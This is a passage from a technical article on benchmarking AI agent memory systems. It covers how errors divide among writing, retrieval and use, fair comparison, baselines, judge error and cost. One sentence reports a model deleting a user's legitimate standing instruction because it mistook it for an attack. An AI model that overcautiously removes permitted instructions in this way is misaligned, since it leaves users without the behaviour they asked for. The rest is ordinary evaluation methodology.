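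A final score counts each of these as one wrong answer. Suppose two systems both score 60%, one because it loses facts while writing them to memory and the other because it searches badly. Better search will help only the second system, which still has the facts.

### Comparison runs

Testers can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by giving the same answer model the same questions and varying how much of the history it sees. In a no-history run, the model sees only the question, so any correct answers come from guesswork or pretrained knowledge. In a full-context run, it reads the whole history without a memory system. In an oracle run, it reads only the records that support the answer.

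Gao and colleagues report these main results for MemDerive:

| What the answer model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text returned by one of four memory systems | 30.41–48.30% |
| Text returned by BM25 | 58.28% |
| Whole history | 79.84% |
| Supporting records only | 96.01% |

The oracle run fell 4 points short of a perfect score. No memory system could recover those points, because the fault lies in the answer model, the questions or the wording of the records. The model scored another 16 points lower when it read the whole history, because it had to pick out the evidence itself. Mem0, the best of the four memory systems, scored 32 points below the whole-history run.

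The size of these differences depends on the set-up. The answer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran with reasoning switched off. On a sample of 400 questions, medium reasoning raised full-context accuracy from 80.00% to 93.25%, so most of the 16-point loss came from making the model answer without reasoning. BM25's ten-point lead over Mem0 also shrinks when the limit is on the amount of text instead of the number of items. With 16,000 tokens each, BM25 led by 1.5 points, or six questions out of 400.

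A no-history run also shows which questions to remove. For *RECON*, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the case files. The main evaluation leaves out the 190 questions that at least two of the models answered correctly.

A comparison run is easiest to interpret if it changes only one thing. *RECON* also includes a run that gives the model the dependency graph behind each case instead of the written case file. The best accuracy rose from 22.4% to 54.6%, but the graph both removes the need to search through prose and presents the evidence in a tidier format. In separate runs, cutting the prose down to the relevant evidence added 20.6 points, and converting that evidence to structured data added another 20.5. About half of the improvement therefore came from the tidier format.

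### Separating storage from retrieval

The three comparison runs show how much a memory system loses, but not whether it does so in writing or in searching. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, add a run with perfect search over whatever the system itself stored. Let P₁ be accuracy in normal operation, P₂ accuracy with this perfect search, and P₃ accuracy when the answer model receives the relevant passages of the original history. Then

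read error = P₂ − P₁

write error = P₃ − P₂

use error = 1 − P₃.

The three errors add up to 1 − P₁, the share of answers that are wrong. If a system scores 50% normally, 65% with perfect search and 90% with the original passages, then 15 points are read error, 25 are write error and 10 are use error. Better search could raise this system's score by at most 15 points.

The perfect search also returns competing values, such as outdated ones, without indicating which is correct, so the answer model still has to choose. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger answer model helps much less when a system stores raw text than when the model gets the full history, because the model can't use passages that the search doesn't return. The choice of model mattered more when the same model also wrote the memory. They treat the three error rates as evidence of which stage probably failed, not as an exact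 account of causes.

This method requires access to the store, because without it a fact that the system never stored looks the same as one that it failed to find. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them on LoCoMo. Retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, and failures to use retrieved evidence for only 4% to 8%. But the paper's "retrieval failures" include cases in which the stored memory lacked the necessary detail.

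*Know It, Act on It* (2026) has a similar problem. It examines 722 cases in which an agent using Mem0 could state a user's preference but didn't act on it. If the agent succeeds when given the original conversation passage, the case counts as a retrieval failure. However, an agent whose memory had never stored the preference properly would also succeed when given the passage. *Keep It InMind* (2026) scores only whether the fact reached the answer model and whether the reply applied it, without attributing a missing fact to storage or retrieval.

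### Asking about each intermediate fact

When an answer depends on many records, even "retrieval failure" is vague, because it doesn't identify the missing record. Gao and colleagues can be more specific because their derivation graphs contain the correct value of every intermediate fact. They turned these facts into 2,818 additional questions, covering 1,029 of the benchmark's questions, and ask each one in two ways:

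- **In the context of the larger question.** The answer model receives the text that the memory system returned for the question one level up. This shows whether the fact was available when the system needed it.
- **Directly.** The memory system receives the intermediate question as a new request and returns new text. This shows whether the system can supply the fact at all.

The diagnosis uses the answers given in context. It starts at the wrong final answer and follows every wrong input down the graph until it reaches a wrong fact that has no inputs or whose inputs are all correct. The derivation first went wrong at that fact. If several branches fail, there are several such facts, which Gao and colleagues call the failure frontier.

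Programmers have used the same rule since the 1980s. A step is the source of an error if its result is wrong even though everything it relies on is right. *Report on a User Test and Extension of a Type Debugger* (2014) credits the rule to Ehud Shapiro, who devised it for programs written in Prolog.

The direct question then determines the kind of failure:

| Class | Answer to the direct question | What went wrong |
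|---|---|---|
| Ungathered | Correct | The system can supply the fact, but did not do so for the larger question |
| Unretrievable | Wrong, for a recorded fact or rule | The system cannot supply the current fact or rule even on request |
| Misderived | Wrong, for a derived state | The inputs were available, but the result was wrong |

The method needs no access to a system's internals, so it works on any memory that can answer questions. For the same reason, "unretrievable" covers both facts the system never stored and facts it stored but can't find. A tester has to inspect the store, as described earlier, to tell these apart.

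### Three foreign trips instead of two

In the example of Vera's business trips, the correct answer in August is two, because Trip-Grus now goes to Corby, in her home country. Suppose a system answers three. Its answers to the intermediate questions are:

| Fact | Answer in context | Answer when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's home country | Corvia (correct) | Not needed |
| Vera's trips | Anser, Grus and Ibex (correct) | Not needed |
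| Country of Trip-Anser | Meleth (correct) | Not needed |
| Country of Trip-Ibex | Drossel (correct) | Not needed |
| Country of Trip-Grus | Drossel (wrong) | Not needed |
| Destination of Trip-Grus | Halewick (wrong) | Halewick (wrong) |
| Country that Corby is in | Missing (wrong) | Corvia (correct) |

The country of Trip-Grus is wrong, but both of its inputs are also wrong, so the search continues to the last two rows. The system gives the destination from the cancelled booking even when asked directly, so the current destination is unretrievable. The location of Corby is ungathered, because the system can supply it but didn't return it when working out the trip's country.

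This shows which facts were wrong, but not whether they caused the wrong total. Gao and colleagues therefore rebuild the answer from individual facts in two ways. One recovery test uses the system's own answers to the direct questions. Those answers now include Corby's location but still give Halewick as the destination. Together they don't determine the trip's country, so the count remains wrong.

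The other recovery test replaces any wrong facts at the bottom with the correct ones. With Corby as the destination, Trip-Grus is in Corvia and the count is two, so the outdated booking caused the error. Better questions to the system would not have fixed this answer, because the system has to stop returning the old booking.

### What the intermediate questions revealed

The memory systems differed most in how well they returned rules, such as the conditions for reimbursing a trip. These are the shares of direct questions that each system answered correctly:

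| System | Recorded facts | Rules | Derived states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| Embedding retrieval | 90% | 73% | 43% |
| Mem0 | 90% | 17% | 46% |
| Cognee | 93% | 84% | 50% |
| MemoryOS | 80% | 76% | 27% |
| LightMem | 56% | 8% | 26% |

Mem0 returned nearly all facts but only 17% of rules. Gao and colleagues explain that extraction designed for facts tends to drop policies and exceptions when it summarises. A system with this weakness could do well on a test of single facts and still fail every calculation that depends on a rule.

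The next table covers only wrong answers. It shows how many contained each kind of failure and how many each recovery test repaired.

| System | Ungathered | Unretrievable | Misderived | Repaired with the system's own answers | Repaired with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 67% | 62% | 38% | 62% | 67% |
| Embedding retrieval | 76% | 62% | 24% | 38% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 56% | 22% | 33% | 39% |
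| Cognee | 70% | 57% | 30% | 52% | 65% |
| MemoryOS | 85% | 65% | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| LightMem | 61% | 83% | 9% | 9% | 48% |

For the four memory systems, 61% to 85% of wrong answers involved a fact the system had not gathered. Rebuilding answers from a system's own partial answers raised accuracy by up to 30 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is gathering information, not storing it, and recommend that a memory system break a complex request into requests for its parts. LightMem is an exception because it had lost so much evidence that its partial answers repaired only 9% of its mistakes.

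The conclusion is stronger than the table supports. More than half of each system's wrong answers also involved a fact that the system could not retrieve, so gathering was often not the only clear problem. The percentages are also consistent with only 40 diagnosed questions, with 18 to 26 wrong answers per system. The 30-point gain, which comes from Cognee alone, would then be 12 questions. Mem0 would have 18 wrong answers, of which 14 involved a fact it did not gather and 10 involved a fact it could not retrieve, so at least six involved both.

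Even with correct evidence, 61% of Mem0's wrong answers stayed wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute these remaining failures to how the answer model combines facts. But the same model answered 96% of all questions correctly when it read the supporting records at once. The diagnosed questions may have been harder than average, or rebuilding an answer step by step may introduce mistakes.

### When a correct answer is luck

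A system can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by guessing, and two mistakes can cancel out in a count. Suppose a system uses Trip-Grus's cancelled booking in Halewick and also overlooks the booking for Trip-Ibex. It counts Trip-Anser and Trip-Grus as foreign and answers two, which is correct.

MemDerive's citation score, mentioned earlier, is meant to catch such cases by requiring a precision and a recall of at least 0.5. Let E be the records that the answer cites, S the support, and W a minimal supporting set. Then

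precision = |E ∩ S| / |E|

recall = the highest value of |E ∩ W| / |W| over all minimal supporting sets.

Precision counts every supporting record, so citing a second source for the same fact does not lower it. The 0.5 threshold rules out an answer with irrelevant citations, but it can still pass one that is correct by luck. If the system in the example cites records 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, six of its seven citations are supporting records, so precision is 0.86. Those six cover six of the nine records in the minimal supporting set, so recall is 0.67 and the answer passes. Only the citation of record 7, the cancelled booking, reveals the mistake. Gao and colleagues therefore also report how often systems cite outdated records. Mem0 did so in 20.33% of its answers to the quarter of questions with the oldest evidence.

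The citation scores for Mem0 and LightMem need to be read with extra care because neither system returns the identifiers of the original records. The researchers had to map each system's memories back to those records.

### When a faulty record looks like good evidence

A citation also doesn't show that the stored record is accurate. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in a memory of conversations with images. They compared each planted error with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences, because any change to the memory can affect later model outputs.

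Of 133 planted wrong values, 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. They led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for the harmless edits, and 97% of those wrong answers quoted the faulty record. The error raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record contained the correct value, compared with 10 points when other evidence was available.

Anyone who assumes the quoted record is correct will blame the answer model for a mistake made when the memory was written. Jiang and colleagues had the model that built the memory look for the planted errors. It found no problem in two thirds of the cases with a wrong value when it wasn't told that the answer was wrong. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to the answering stage, because the record seemed to support the answer.

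MemDerive avoids this problem by comparing each intermediate fact with a known correct value. *MemTrace* by Deng, Zhong and colleagues (one of two unrelated 2026 papers with that title) avoids it by adding code that logs each operation in a memory system, along with its inputs and outputs. It then looks for the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have allowed the later steps to succeed.

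This locates the fault more precisely than questioning the system from outside, but it requires the system's source code and a lot of work. People labelled the faulty operation in 160 failures from four systems. The best automatic method, using GPT-5.4, identified the right operation in 46.25% of them. It was correct for 87.5% of the failures with ordinary retrieval, but for only 35% of those with EverMemOS, a more complex memory system. *MEME*'s traces of a single episode, described earlier, also follow a fact through each system, but only for one question.

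### Why studies blame different stages

The other *MemTrace*, by Long, Chen and colleagues, seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Of 300 questions, 59 were answered correctly. The evidence was out of reach for 21 of the others, and within reach but not used successfully for 220. Long and colleagues conclude that the main problem is using evidence rather than retrieving it.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of reaching the evidence. Long and colleagues counted evidence as reachable if the separate embedding search mentioned earlier found the right conversation. Yuan and colleagues looked at what the answer model received. If Mem0 holds a fact but doesn't return it, Yuan and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure, while Long and colleagues may count it as unused evidence. Gao and colleagues would call the same fact ungathered if Mem0 returned it when queried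 for it directly.

The stage at which errors occur also depends on the task. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that 61% to 62% of errors by Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred after the system had retrieved the necessary memory. Some of its tasks require weighing a memory against conflicting evidence or choosing which memory is valid, so a system can retrieve the right text and still answer wrongly. On *RECON*, which requires long chains of reasoning, raw retrieval systems answered only 20.6% of questions correctly when they had retrieved all the evidence, and 1.3% when some of it was missing.

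The stage at which answers go wrong also depends on the memory system. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), unused evidence accounted for a larger share of failures in stronger systems, although missing evidence remained the most common cause. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) manually classified errors about the source of a fact. Each system made six to nine errors in reading what it had retained, but systems that compressed the history more heavily lost more information in storage.

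Jiang and colleagues traced failures by replacing the output of one stage at a time with a correct one and checking whether the answer became correct. They could trace 394 of the 467 failures in their own system. Of the traced failures, retrieval caused 34%, writing 18%, updating 10% and the answer model 38%.

### Who supplies the intermediate steps

MemDerive's diagnosis works because the benchmark specifies which smaller facts make up each answer. In use, an agent has to identify these facts itself. When Jiang and colleagues let a model choose the facts it needed, it often failed on questions that asked for a sum or count over several conversations. In 81% of the wrong answers to such questions, the model listed the total itself as the missing fact, instead of the items to add up. Since no record stated the total, the diagnosis placed 18 of these 22 errors at the writing stage.

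A system could therefore gain up to 30 points if someone else broke the question down correctly. Even then the gain isn't certain, since splitting the questions helped only some systems in the earlier paired study.

Even a correct breakdown may not identify a single cause. In an example from *CUE-Mem* (2026), the system omits a detail of an image when writing to memory. The search then finds nothing relevant, and the answer model makes an unsupported guess. Jiang and colleagues would label this a writing error because they blame the earliest faulty stage, while Yuan and colleagues would call it a retrieval failure because they classify what the answer model received.

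## Comparing memory systems fairly

Studies that attribute wrong answers to different stages also report different scores for the same system. Published scores for Mem0 on LongMemEval range from 57.0% to 94.4%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured 57.0% when they compared memory systems with raw retrieval, and Gao and colleagues measured 84.00%. The 94.4% is the company's own figure, from its *State of AI Agent Memory 2026*.

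All three figures can be correct, because they describe different set-ups. Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran a September 2025 version of Mem0 and used a small open model, Qwen3-30B, both to write the memories and to answer. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the answer model and a stricter judge prompt than the original benchmark's. Mem0's figure is for an algorithm it released in April 2026. In *Agent memory benchmarks are baked*, written for SurrealDB, a database company that sells its own memory product, Hitchcock (2026) likens such scores to recipes whose ingredients are the answer model, the judge, the prompts and the scoring rule.

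### What has to be equal

A system's settings can matter more than the choice of system. In their study of twelve systems, Zhou, Li and colleagues ran MemOS on LoCoMo with two settings for writing memories. The fast setting had an F1 of 40.8 and the fine-grained one 5.0, which would put MemOS at either the top or the bottom of the variants they compared. On LongMemEval, the fine-grained setting did slightly better. Testers should therefore publish the version and settings of every system, and put as much effort into tuning competing systems as their own.

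Systems that retrieve the same number of items can give the answer model different amounts of text. With ten items, Zhou, Wang and colleagues' raw retrieval used about 1,800 tokens per answer when each item was one message, and 4,700 when each was a message with its reply. In their original configurations, LightMem used 700 tokens per answer and A-Mem 15,700. The team therefore also tested every system with limits of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

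The answer model and its prompt should also be the same in at least one set of runs, although a shared prompt can disadvantage a system that was designed around its own. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested the systems both in their original configurations, which show what a developer would get from installing each one, and in a shared set-up, which shows what the stored memory contributes.

Many products continue to process a message after accepting it. Petrov and colleagues waited for this work to finish before asking each question, which sometimes took minutes. This is fair for comparing the finished memories, but it hides a delay that users would notice, because a customer who corrects an address may ask about the delivery ten seconds later. A tester can report the waiting time alongside the accuracy.

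Small differences may be chance. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n).

A system that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. Comparing two systems is more precise when both answer the same questions. If only the first system is right on b questions and only the second is right on c, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With b = 40, c = 25 and n = 500, the first system leads by 3 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the lead could still be due to chance.

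This calculation covers only the choice of questions. A language model may also extract different facts each time it reads the same history, so a repeated run has to rebuild the memory instead of just asking the questions again.

agent-memory-bench enforces several of these conditions in software. Every system receives the same history and stores it through its own published interface. An agent then works on the same tasks in a fresh environment with only that system's memory installed, and a program checks the agent's output by running it. The Agent Memory Leaderboard (2026) instead puts open-source, closed-source and commercial entries in separate divisions.

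### The baselines a memory system has to beat

A comparison of memory systems should include keyword retrieval with BM25. BM25 does almost no processing when it stores information, so comparing other systems with it shows how much their extra processing helps. On MemDerive, for example, Mem0 would look like the best available system on a hard test if BM25 weren't in the comparison.

A fair comparison also needs a strong baseline. On LongMemEval, Zhou, Wang and colleagues' raw retrieval baseline scored 63.2% with a small, older embedding model and 78.0% with a newer one. LightMem scored 64.0%, so it narrowly beats the baseline with the older model but trails the one with the newer model by 14 points.

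Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, improved raw retrieval in an even simpler way. An embedding of a whole conversation averages over its subjects, so one relevant sentence in a long conversation barely affects it. They instead gave each conversation the score of its best-matching turn:

S(c, q) = max over turns t in c of s(q, t),

where c is a conversation, q the question and s the similarity. On LoCoMo, the three top-ranked conversations then contained 69.39% of the evidence, compared with 56.85% for the best of the more elaborate systems. Their full method, Nano-Memory, also has a language model delete irrelevant text before answering. It had the best F1, although the answer model was the old and small GPT-4o mini.

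The full-context baseline shows whether a memory system is needed. If the history fits in the context window and the model answers better by reading all of it, a memory system is worth using only if it saves money or time, or can handle longer histories.

An agent that searches the raw log is a different kind of baseline, because it can rephrase a query, search again and count rows with a program. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that an agent with search and SQL queries over its own event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major benchmarks. He attributes this to memory systems discarding detail before the question is asked. Kumar works at Hatchery, which is proposing its own memory design on this basis.

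Letta (2025) gives another reason to expect such agents to do well. Developers train models heavily on coding tasks, so the models are already good at using files, whereas a knowledge graph may be harder for them to understand. But these agents vary in quality, as their very different scores in the experiment on shared lunch bills show.

### xmemory's end-to-end test

Petrov and colleagues' main comparison of complete memory systems shows how much these choices matter. They built four datasets with the same structure, on companies, education, medicine and finance, and ran the comparison separately on each. The corporate dataset's schema has employees, companies and projects, and relations for who works where and on what.

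The histories go through seven kinds of change:

- new facts
- an updated field, such as a new job title after a promotion
- a field that becomes unknown, such as an employee's department
- a changed relation, when someone switches employers
- a deleted relation, when someone leaves a project
- a new name, when the company Initech becomes Initrode
- a deletion with consequences, when the company dissolves and all its jobs and assignments end

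The team asked some questions again after each relevant change. The correct answer to "Which company does Alice Smith work at now?" changes three times, because she switches employers twice and a company is renamed. Other questions cover how many projects were active in a given year, which of two projects started earlier, and who is unemployed after the company dissolves.

An LLM judge compared the facts in each answer with the reference. The last column of the table is reconstructed from the published percentages.

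| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct / false / missed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xmemory | 99.15% | 95.12% | 97.10% | 117 / 1 / 6 |
| Mem0 without graph | 89.08% | 85.48% | 87.24% | 106 / 13 / 18 |
| Cognee | 86.18% | 86.18% | 86.18% | 106 / 17 / 17 |
| Mem0 with graph | 88.24% | 84.00% | 86.07% | 105 / 14 / 20 |
| Supermemory | 80.49% | 80.49% | 80.49% | 99 / 24 / 24 |
| Zep | 77.44% | 83.06% | 80.16% | 103 / 30 / 21 |

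The design has several strengths. The questions need little reasoning, so a wrong answer usually points to a memory failure. Asking again after each change catches systems that store a fact correctly but then fail to update it. The other four products all used the same answer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the data are public. As the team expected, most mistakes were in questions about current state. Mem0 without its graph gave 12 of its 13 false facts on those questions.

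The lead over the other systems is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of those systems is not reliable. Mem0 and Cognee apparently got the same number of facts right. The test covers only about 124 facts, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, though it does for the insurance claims.

It is harder to say what produced the lead. Petrov and colleagues wrote the test and sell the winning system, xmemory, whose schema matched the questions. They also ran xmemory in its most thorough mode, in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks what Sonnet extracts. The lead could come from the schema, the checking, the extra model calls or the structured queries. Separating these would require an ablation, which removes one part at a time. It would also help to ask about something the schema has no field for, such as why Alice changed jobs.

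The team addresses several of these objections. They describe the experiment as a comparison of products as developers would use them, rather than of components. They left out a hand-built baseline of keyword and embedding search because they expected the products, which already combine several search methods, to be stronger. They acknowledge that the makers of the other systems might find better settings, and invite them to run the datasets and publish the results. They list controlled tests of retrieval methods as future work.

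The reply about baselines is the weakest, because a product that combines several methods does not necessarily beat a simple method. All four memory systems in MemDerive, including Mem0 and Cognee, scored below BM25.

### When the ranking changes with the test

Gao and colleagues ran Mem0 and BM25 on two benchmarks with the same answer model, and the order reversed:

| Benchmark | Mem0 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
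| LongMemEval | 84.00% | 78.60% |
| MemDerive | 48.30% | 58.28% |

The lead on LongMemEval is 27 questions out of 500, a little over twice its standard error, assuming the two scores are independent. The lead on MemDerive is about 150 questions out of 1,503. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, although the MemDerive questions come from only ten histories.

A plausible explanation is that many LongMemEval questions are about facts that someone stated in conversation, which are what Mem0 extracts. MemDerive questions require results that depend on many records and on rules, and Mem0 tends to lose the rules. The limit on items also favoured BM25, whose lead nearly disappeared when both systems had the same large token limit.

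In Zhou, Li and colleagues' study, the leader also varied with the benchmark and the measure. Zep had the highest judged accuracy on LongMemEval (48.0%), and MemOS had the most exact matches on LoCoMo (11.5%). On DB-Bench, which tests database operations, putting the whole history in context produced the most exact matches (48.20%), but MemoChat completed the most tasks (55.40%). Two of the study's authors work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS.

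Two studies seem to disagree about whether memory systems beat plain retrieval on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions. Zhou, Li and colleagues found that Zep scored 44.4% and plain embedding retrieval 20.0%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that the best raw retrieval scored 88.9% and the best memory system 79.2%, but they didn't test Zep. Zhou, Li and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact words of the reference answer, and their percentages are consistent with a test of just 45 questions, of which Zep got 20 right and plain retrieval 9.

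### Six memory systems against raw retrieval

Most comparisons change the stored memory, the search method and the prompt at once. Zhou, Wang and colleagues separated them by building each system's memory once, then searching it with all 64 combinations of eight retrieval methods and eight limits on the amount retrieved. They ran the same searches on three forms of raw history: all messages, the user's messages only, and messages paired with their replies.

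In the original configurations, no memory system beat the best raw retrieval on either benchmark. On LongMemEval-S, the best scores were 78.0% for raw retrieval and 64.0% for a memory system. On BEAM, where conversations had about 100,000 tokens, they were 56.2% and 53.9%. Raw retrieval was also strongest overall across the 64 combinations.

With one embedding model and a limit of 1,000 tokens, raw retrieval had a smaller lead, scoring 73.2% to 69.0% on LongMemEval-S and 57.7% to 54.4% on BEAM. It led on most types of question, including some that memory systems are meant to help with. On BEAM's questions about several sessions, for example, it scored 65.5% and the best memory system scored 55.4%. The memory systems' clearest advantage was in abstention, where losing information can help.

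The team then replaced the search on BEAM with a perfect one, which supplied whatever each system had stored from the relevant messages. MemoryBank and A-Mem scored close to raw history, so they had kept most of the useful information. Their best scores with a real search were 21 to 22 points lower. The other four systems scored well below raw history even with perfect search, so better retrieval alone would not close the gap.

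These results strongly support including raw retrieval in every comparison. They are weaker evidence about the memory products available today, because the team used an old version of Mem0 and generated all the memories with Qwen3-30B. A better model might lose less information when it condenses a conversation, which would help the memory systems but not raw retrieval.

### How strong the answer model is

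Many low scores come from models that are small, old or running without reasoning. On MemDerive, reasoning raised the score with the whole history from 80.00% to 93.25%, removing about two thirds of the mistakes. Without reasoning, Mem0 scored 77.25% with a large token limit, which is close to the model's 80.00% with the whole history but well below the 93.25% it reached with reasoning. Reasoning might raise Mem0's score too, but it can't supply records that never reach the answer model.

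The full-context baseline is especially sensitive to the choice of model and to truncation of the history. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o scored 60.6% with the whole history in 2024, while Qwen3-30B scored 22.2% in a test by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, who cut each history to its latest 100,000 tokens and so removed some of the evidence. A memory system is more likely to look useful when compared with the lower score.

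A weaker answer model can reverse the comparison between a memory system and raw retrieval. With the small Qwen3-1.7B, a memory system beat raw retrieval on LongMemEval-S at every token limit, but with larger models it did so only at the tightest limit, 200 tokens. A small model probably benefits more from short, tidy facts, whereas a larger one can find the answer in ordinary conversation.

The ranking of memory systems seems more stable. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested several systems on LoCoMo with four underlying models. MemOS beat the other memory systems with all four, although its F1 varied from 32.2 to 41.2. The main change in the ranking was that A-Mem overtook MemTree with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

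Results with newer models mostly come from companies. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports in *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026) that Meta gives its model Muse Wonder a score of 85.6 on an internal test called MemoryBench, compared with 81.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's description doesn't give the number of questions. The site also ran a 24-item recall test on four models, including Opus and Astra, and all four got every item right, so simple recall no longer separates such models.

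Letta tests harder skills in Context-Bench V2, a private benchmark that gives agents the kind of cluttered memory that builds up in real use. In one task, the memory already contains three dated corrections about office orders when the user complains again. Claude Fable 5 turned the corrections into a general rule, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth dated correction. Models differed least in finding stored information and more in rewriting it. Anthropic's models were the best at rewriting, and GLM-5.2 did poorly at it despite strong coding scores.

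Following the memory's contents was a separate difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5 once deleted a legitimate standing instruction because it mistook it for an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is both the judge in Context-Bench V2 and one of the models under test, so its own results need some caution.

Memory test results also depend on the agent harness, the program that connects a model to its tools and memory. According to ClawBeat's *Five AI agent harnesses took the same memory test* (2026), The New Stack reported in October 2026 that five harnesses got widely different results on Letta's FrontierMemory test.

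### Wrong reference answers and lenient judges

Petrov and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.4% of LoCoMo's labels are wrong, which matches Penfield Labs' count of 99 errors in 1,540 questions. A system that answered every question correctly would match only 1,441 of the 1,540 labels, or 93.6%.

Mem0 reports 92.5% on LoCoMo, or about 1,425 correct answers. Under a strict judge, a perfect system would score 93.6%, only about 16 questions more. A system can score above that if it repeats a mistake in the reference answers or if a lenient judge accepts an answer that doesn't match the reference. Even so, a difference of two or three points between systems near the top of LoCoMo is very weak evidence that one has a better memory.

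Judges add errors of their own. Let a be a system's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The reported score is then

a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f.

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers (f) and rejects 2% of correct ones (m). Systems with true accuracies of 60% and 70% would then score 66.8% and 74.6%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 7.8. The order stays correct as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. It can change if the judge accepts more wrong answers from one system, for instance because its answers are longer.

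Judges seem to err mostly towards leniency, as one did when Yang, Xue and colleagues compared it with software on counting questions. The two rarely disagreed, but the answers were easy to check. A judge can also be inconsistent about what it counts. In xmemory's end-to-end test, all the systems answered the same questions, but the published percentages imply 123 reference facts for some systems and 124 or 125 for others.

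Mistakes in the judge's instructions affect whole categories, as with the BEAM prompt that left out the question. Testers can limit the damage by using software to grade answers that have a fixed form, and by having people grade a sample of answers from every system.

### Scores that companies publish

Mem0 currently reports these results for its own system:

| Benchmark | Score | Tokens per question |
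|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 92.5 | 6,956 |
| LongMemEval | 94.4 | 6,787 |
| BEAM, 1 million tokens | 64.1 | 6,719 |
| BEAM, 10 million tokens | 48.6 | 6,914 |

The company has published its evaluation code, so others can rerun the tests. It attributes the improvement over its earlier algorithm partly to a search that matches on meaning, keywords and names together. The biggest gains were 29.6 points on questions about time and 23.1 on questions that need several pieces of evidence.

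Mem0 also lists competitors' scores, which are much harder to compare. It lists Zep at 80.32% on LoCoMo, or up to 83% with slower settings, and at 71.2% on LongMemEval with GPT-4o. It lists Letta at 74.0% on LoCoMo, from an agent that used GPT-4o mini and ordinary files. The 52.9% for OpenAI's memory feature comes from Mem0's earlier material, and the published table still contains an editor's note to "confirm sourcing before publishing". The models and settings differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much of Mem0's lead comes from its memory.

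The companies disagree about who leads on LoCoMo and about what the scores mean. Letta uses its result to argue that plain files can compete with specialised retrieval. Petrov and colleagues note that Letta has also publicly questioned how others set up and interpret the benchmark. Letta objects to ranking agent frameworks against memory tools, since a developer can combine any framework with any tool and any model. Its own leaderboard therefore compares models.

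Mem0 accepts much of this criticism in general terms. It lists eleven things that can change a score, including the version of the dataset, the delay before questions begin and the use of a second ranking step. It also notes that scores for finding the right memory tend to be higher than scores for the final answer, so the two shouldn't be ranked together.

### What writing and reading cost

Memory systems use tokens and time to store information, which is usually meant to reduce the tokens and time they need to answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured both on LongMemEval-S, in the original configurations.

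| System | Tokens to build a memory | Minutes to build | Tokens per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw retrieval, all messages | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 78.0% |
| LightMem | 113,900 | 6 | 700 | 64.0% |
| HyperMem | 1,802,700 | 88 | 9,200 | 61.8% |
| Mem0 | 697,600 | 42 | 7,000 | 57.0% |
| MemoryBank | 134,100 | 8 | 3,200 | 56.2% |
| A-Mem | 2,718,400 | 215 | 15,800 | 47.4% |
| SimpleMem | 297,700 | 24 | 14,500 | 46.4% |

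Only LightMem used fewer tokens per question than raw retrieval. It saved about 1,100 each time, so it would need

113,900 / 1,100 ≈ 104

questions about the same history to recover the tokens it spent on building the memory. The other systems would never recover them in this set-up.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite on MemDerive. Answering all the questions cost $73.55 with BM25 and $9.13 to $37.67 with the memory systems, plus $0.31 to $2.57 for writing memories. BM25 was expensive because it returned whole sessions. Raw retrieval can therefore be the cheapest or the most expensive option, depending on how much text each retrieved item contains. BM25 searched faster, though, with a median time of 8.1 milliseconds, compared with seconds for Cognee and MemoryOS.

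Petrov and colleagues estimate the tokens used per write, including the reads that follow it, as w + Rr, where w is the tokens per write, r is the tokens per read, and R is the number of reads per write. They assume w = 10 and r = 1 for xmemory, and w = 3 and r = 6 for a system that stores text. With ten reads per write, the text system uses (3 + 60) / (10 + 10) = 3.15 times as many tokens. xmemory uses fewer tokens once there are more than 1.4 reads per write. But these values are assumed units rather than measurements, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues' figures show that real systems can depart far from the expected pattern, in which writes use many tokens and reads use few.

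Slower memory systems gave better answers in Zhou, Li and colleagues' study. They combined six quality scores from LoCoMo and LongMemEval into one number and compared it with the time per question, including a share of the time spent building the memory. LightMem scored 48.3 at 3.7 seconds, MemTree 63.5 at 15.9 and MemoryOS 82.0 at 28.6. Cognee and Zep scored just over 84, but took 116.5 and 155.1 seconds. The faster systems update only a small part of the memory when a message arrives, while the slower ones reorganise much more of it. The time per question would fall if users asked more questions about each history, so a tester should report the time spent writing to memory separately from the time spent reading it.

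## What structured tests leave out of open-ended conversation

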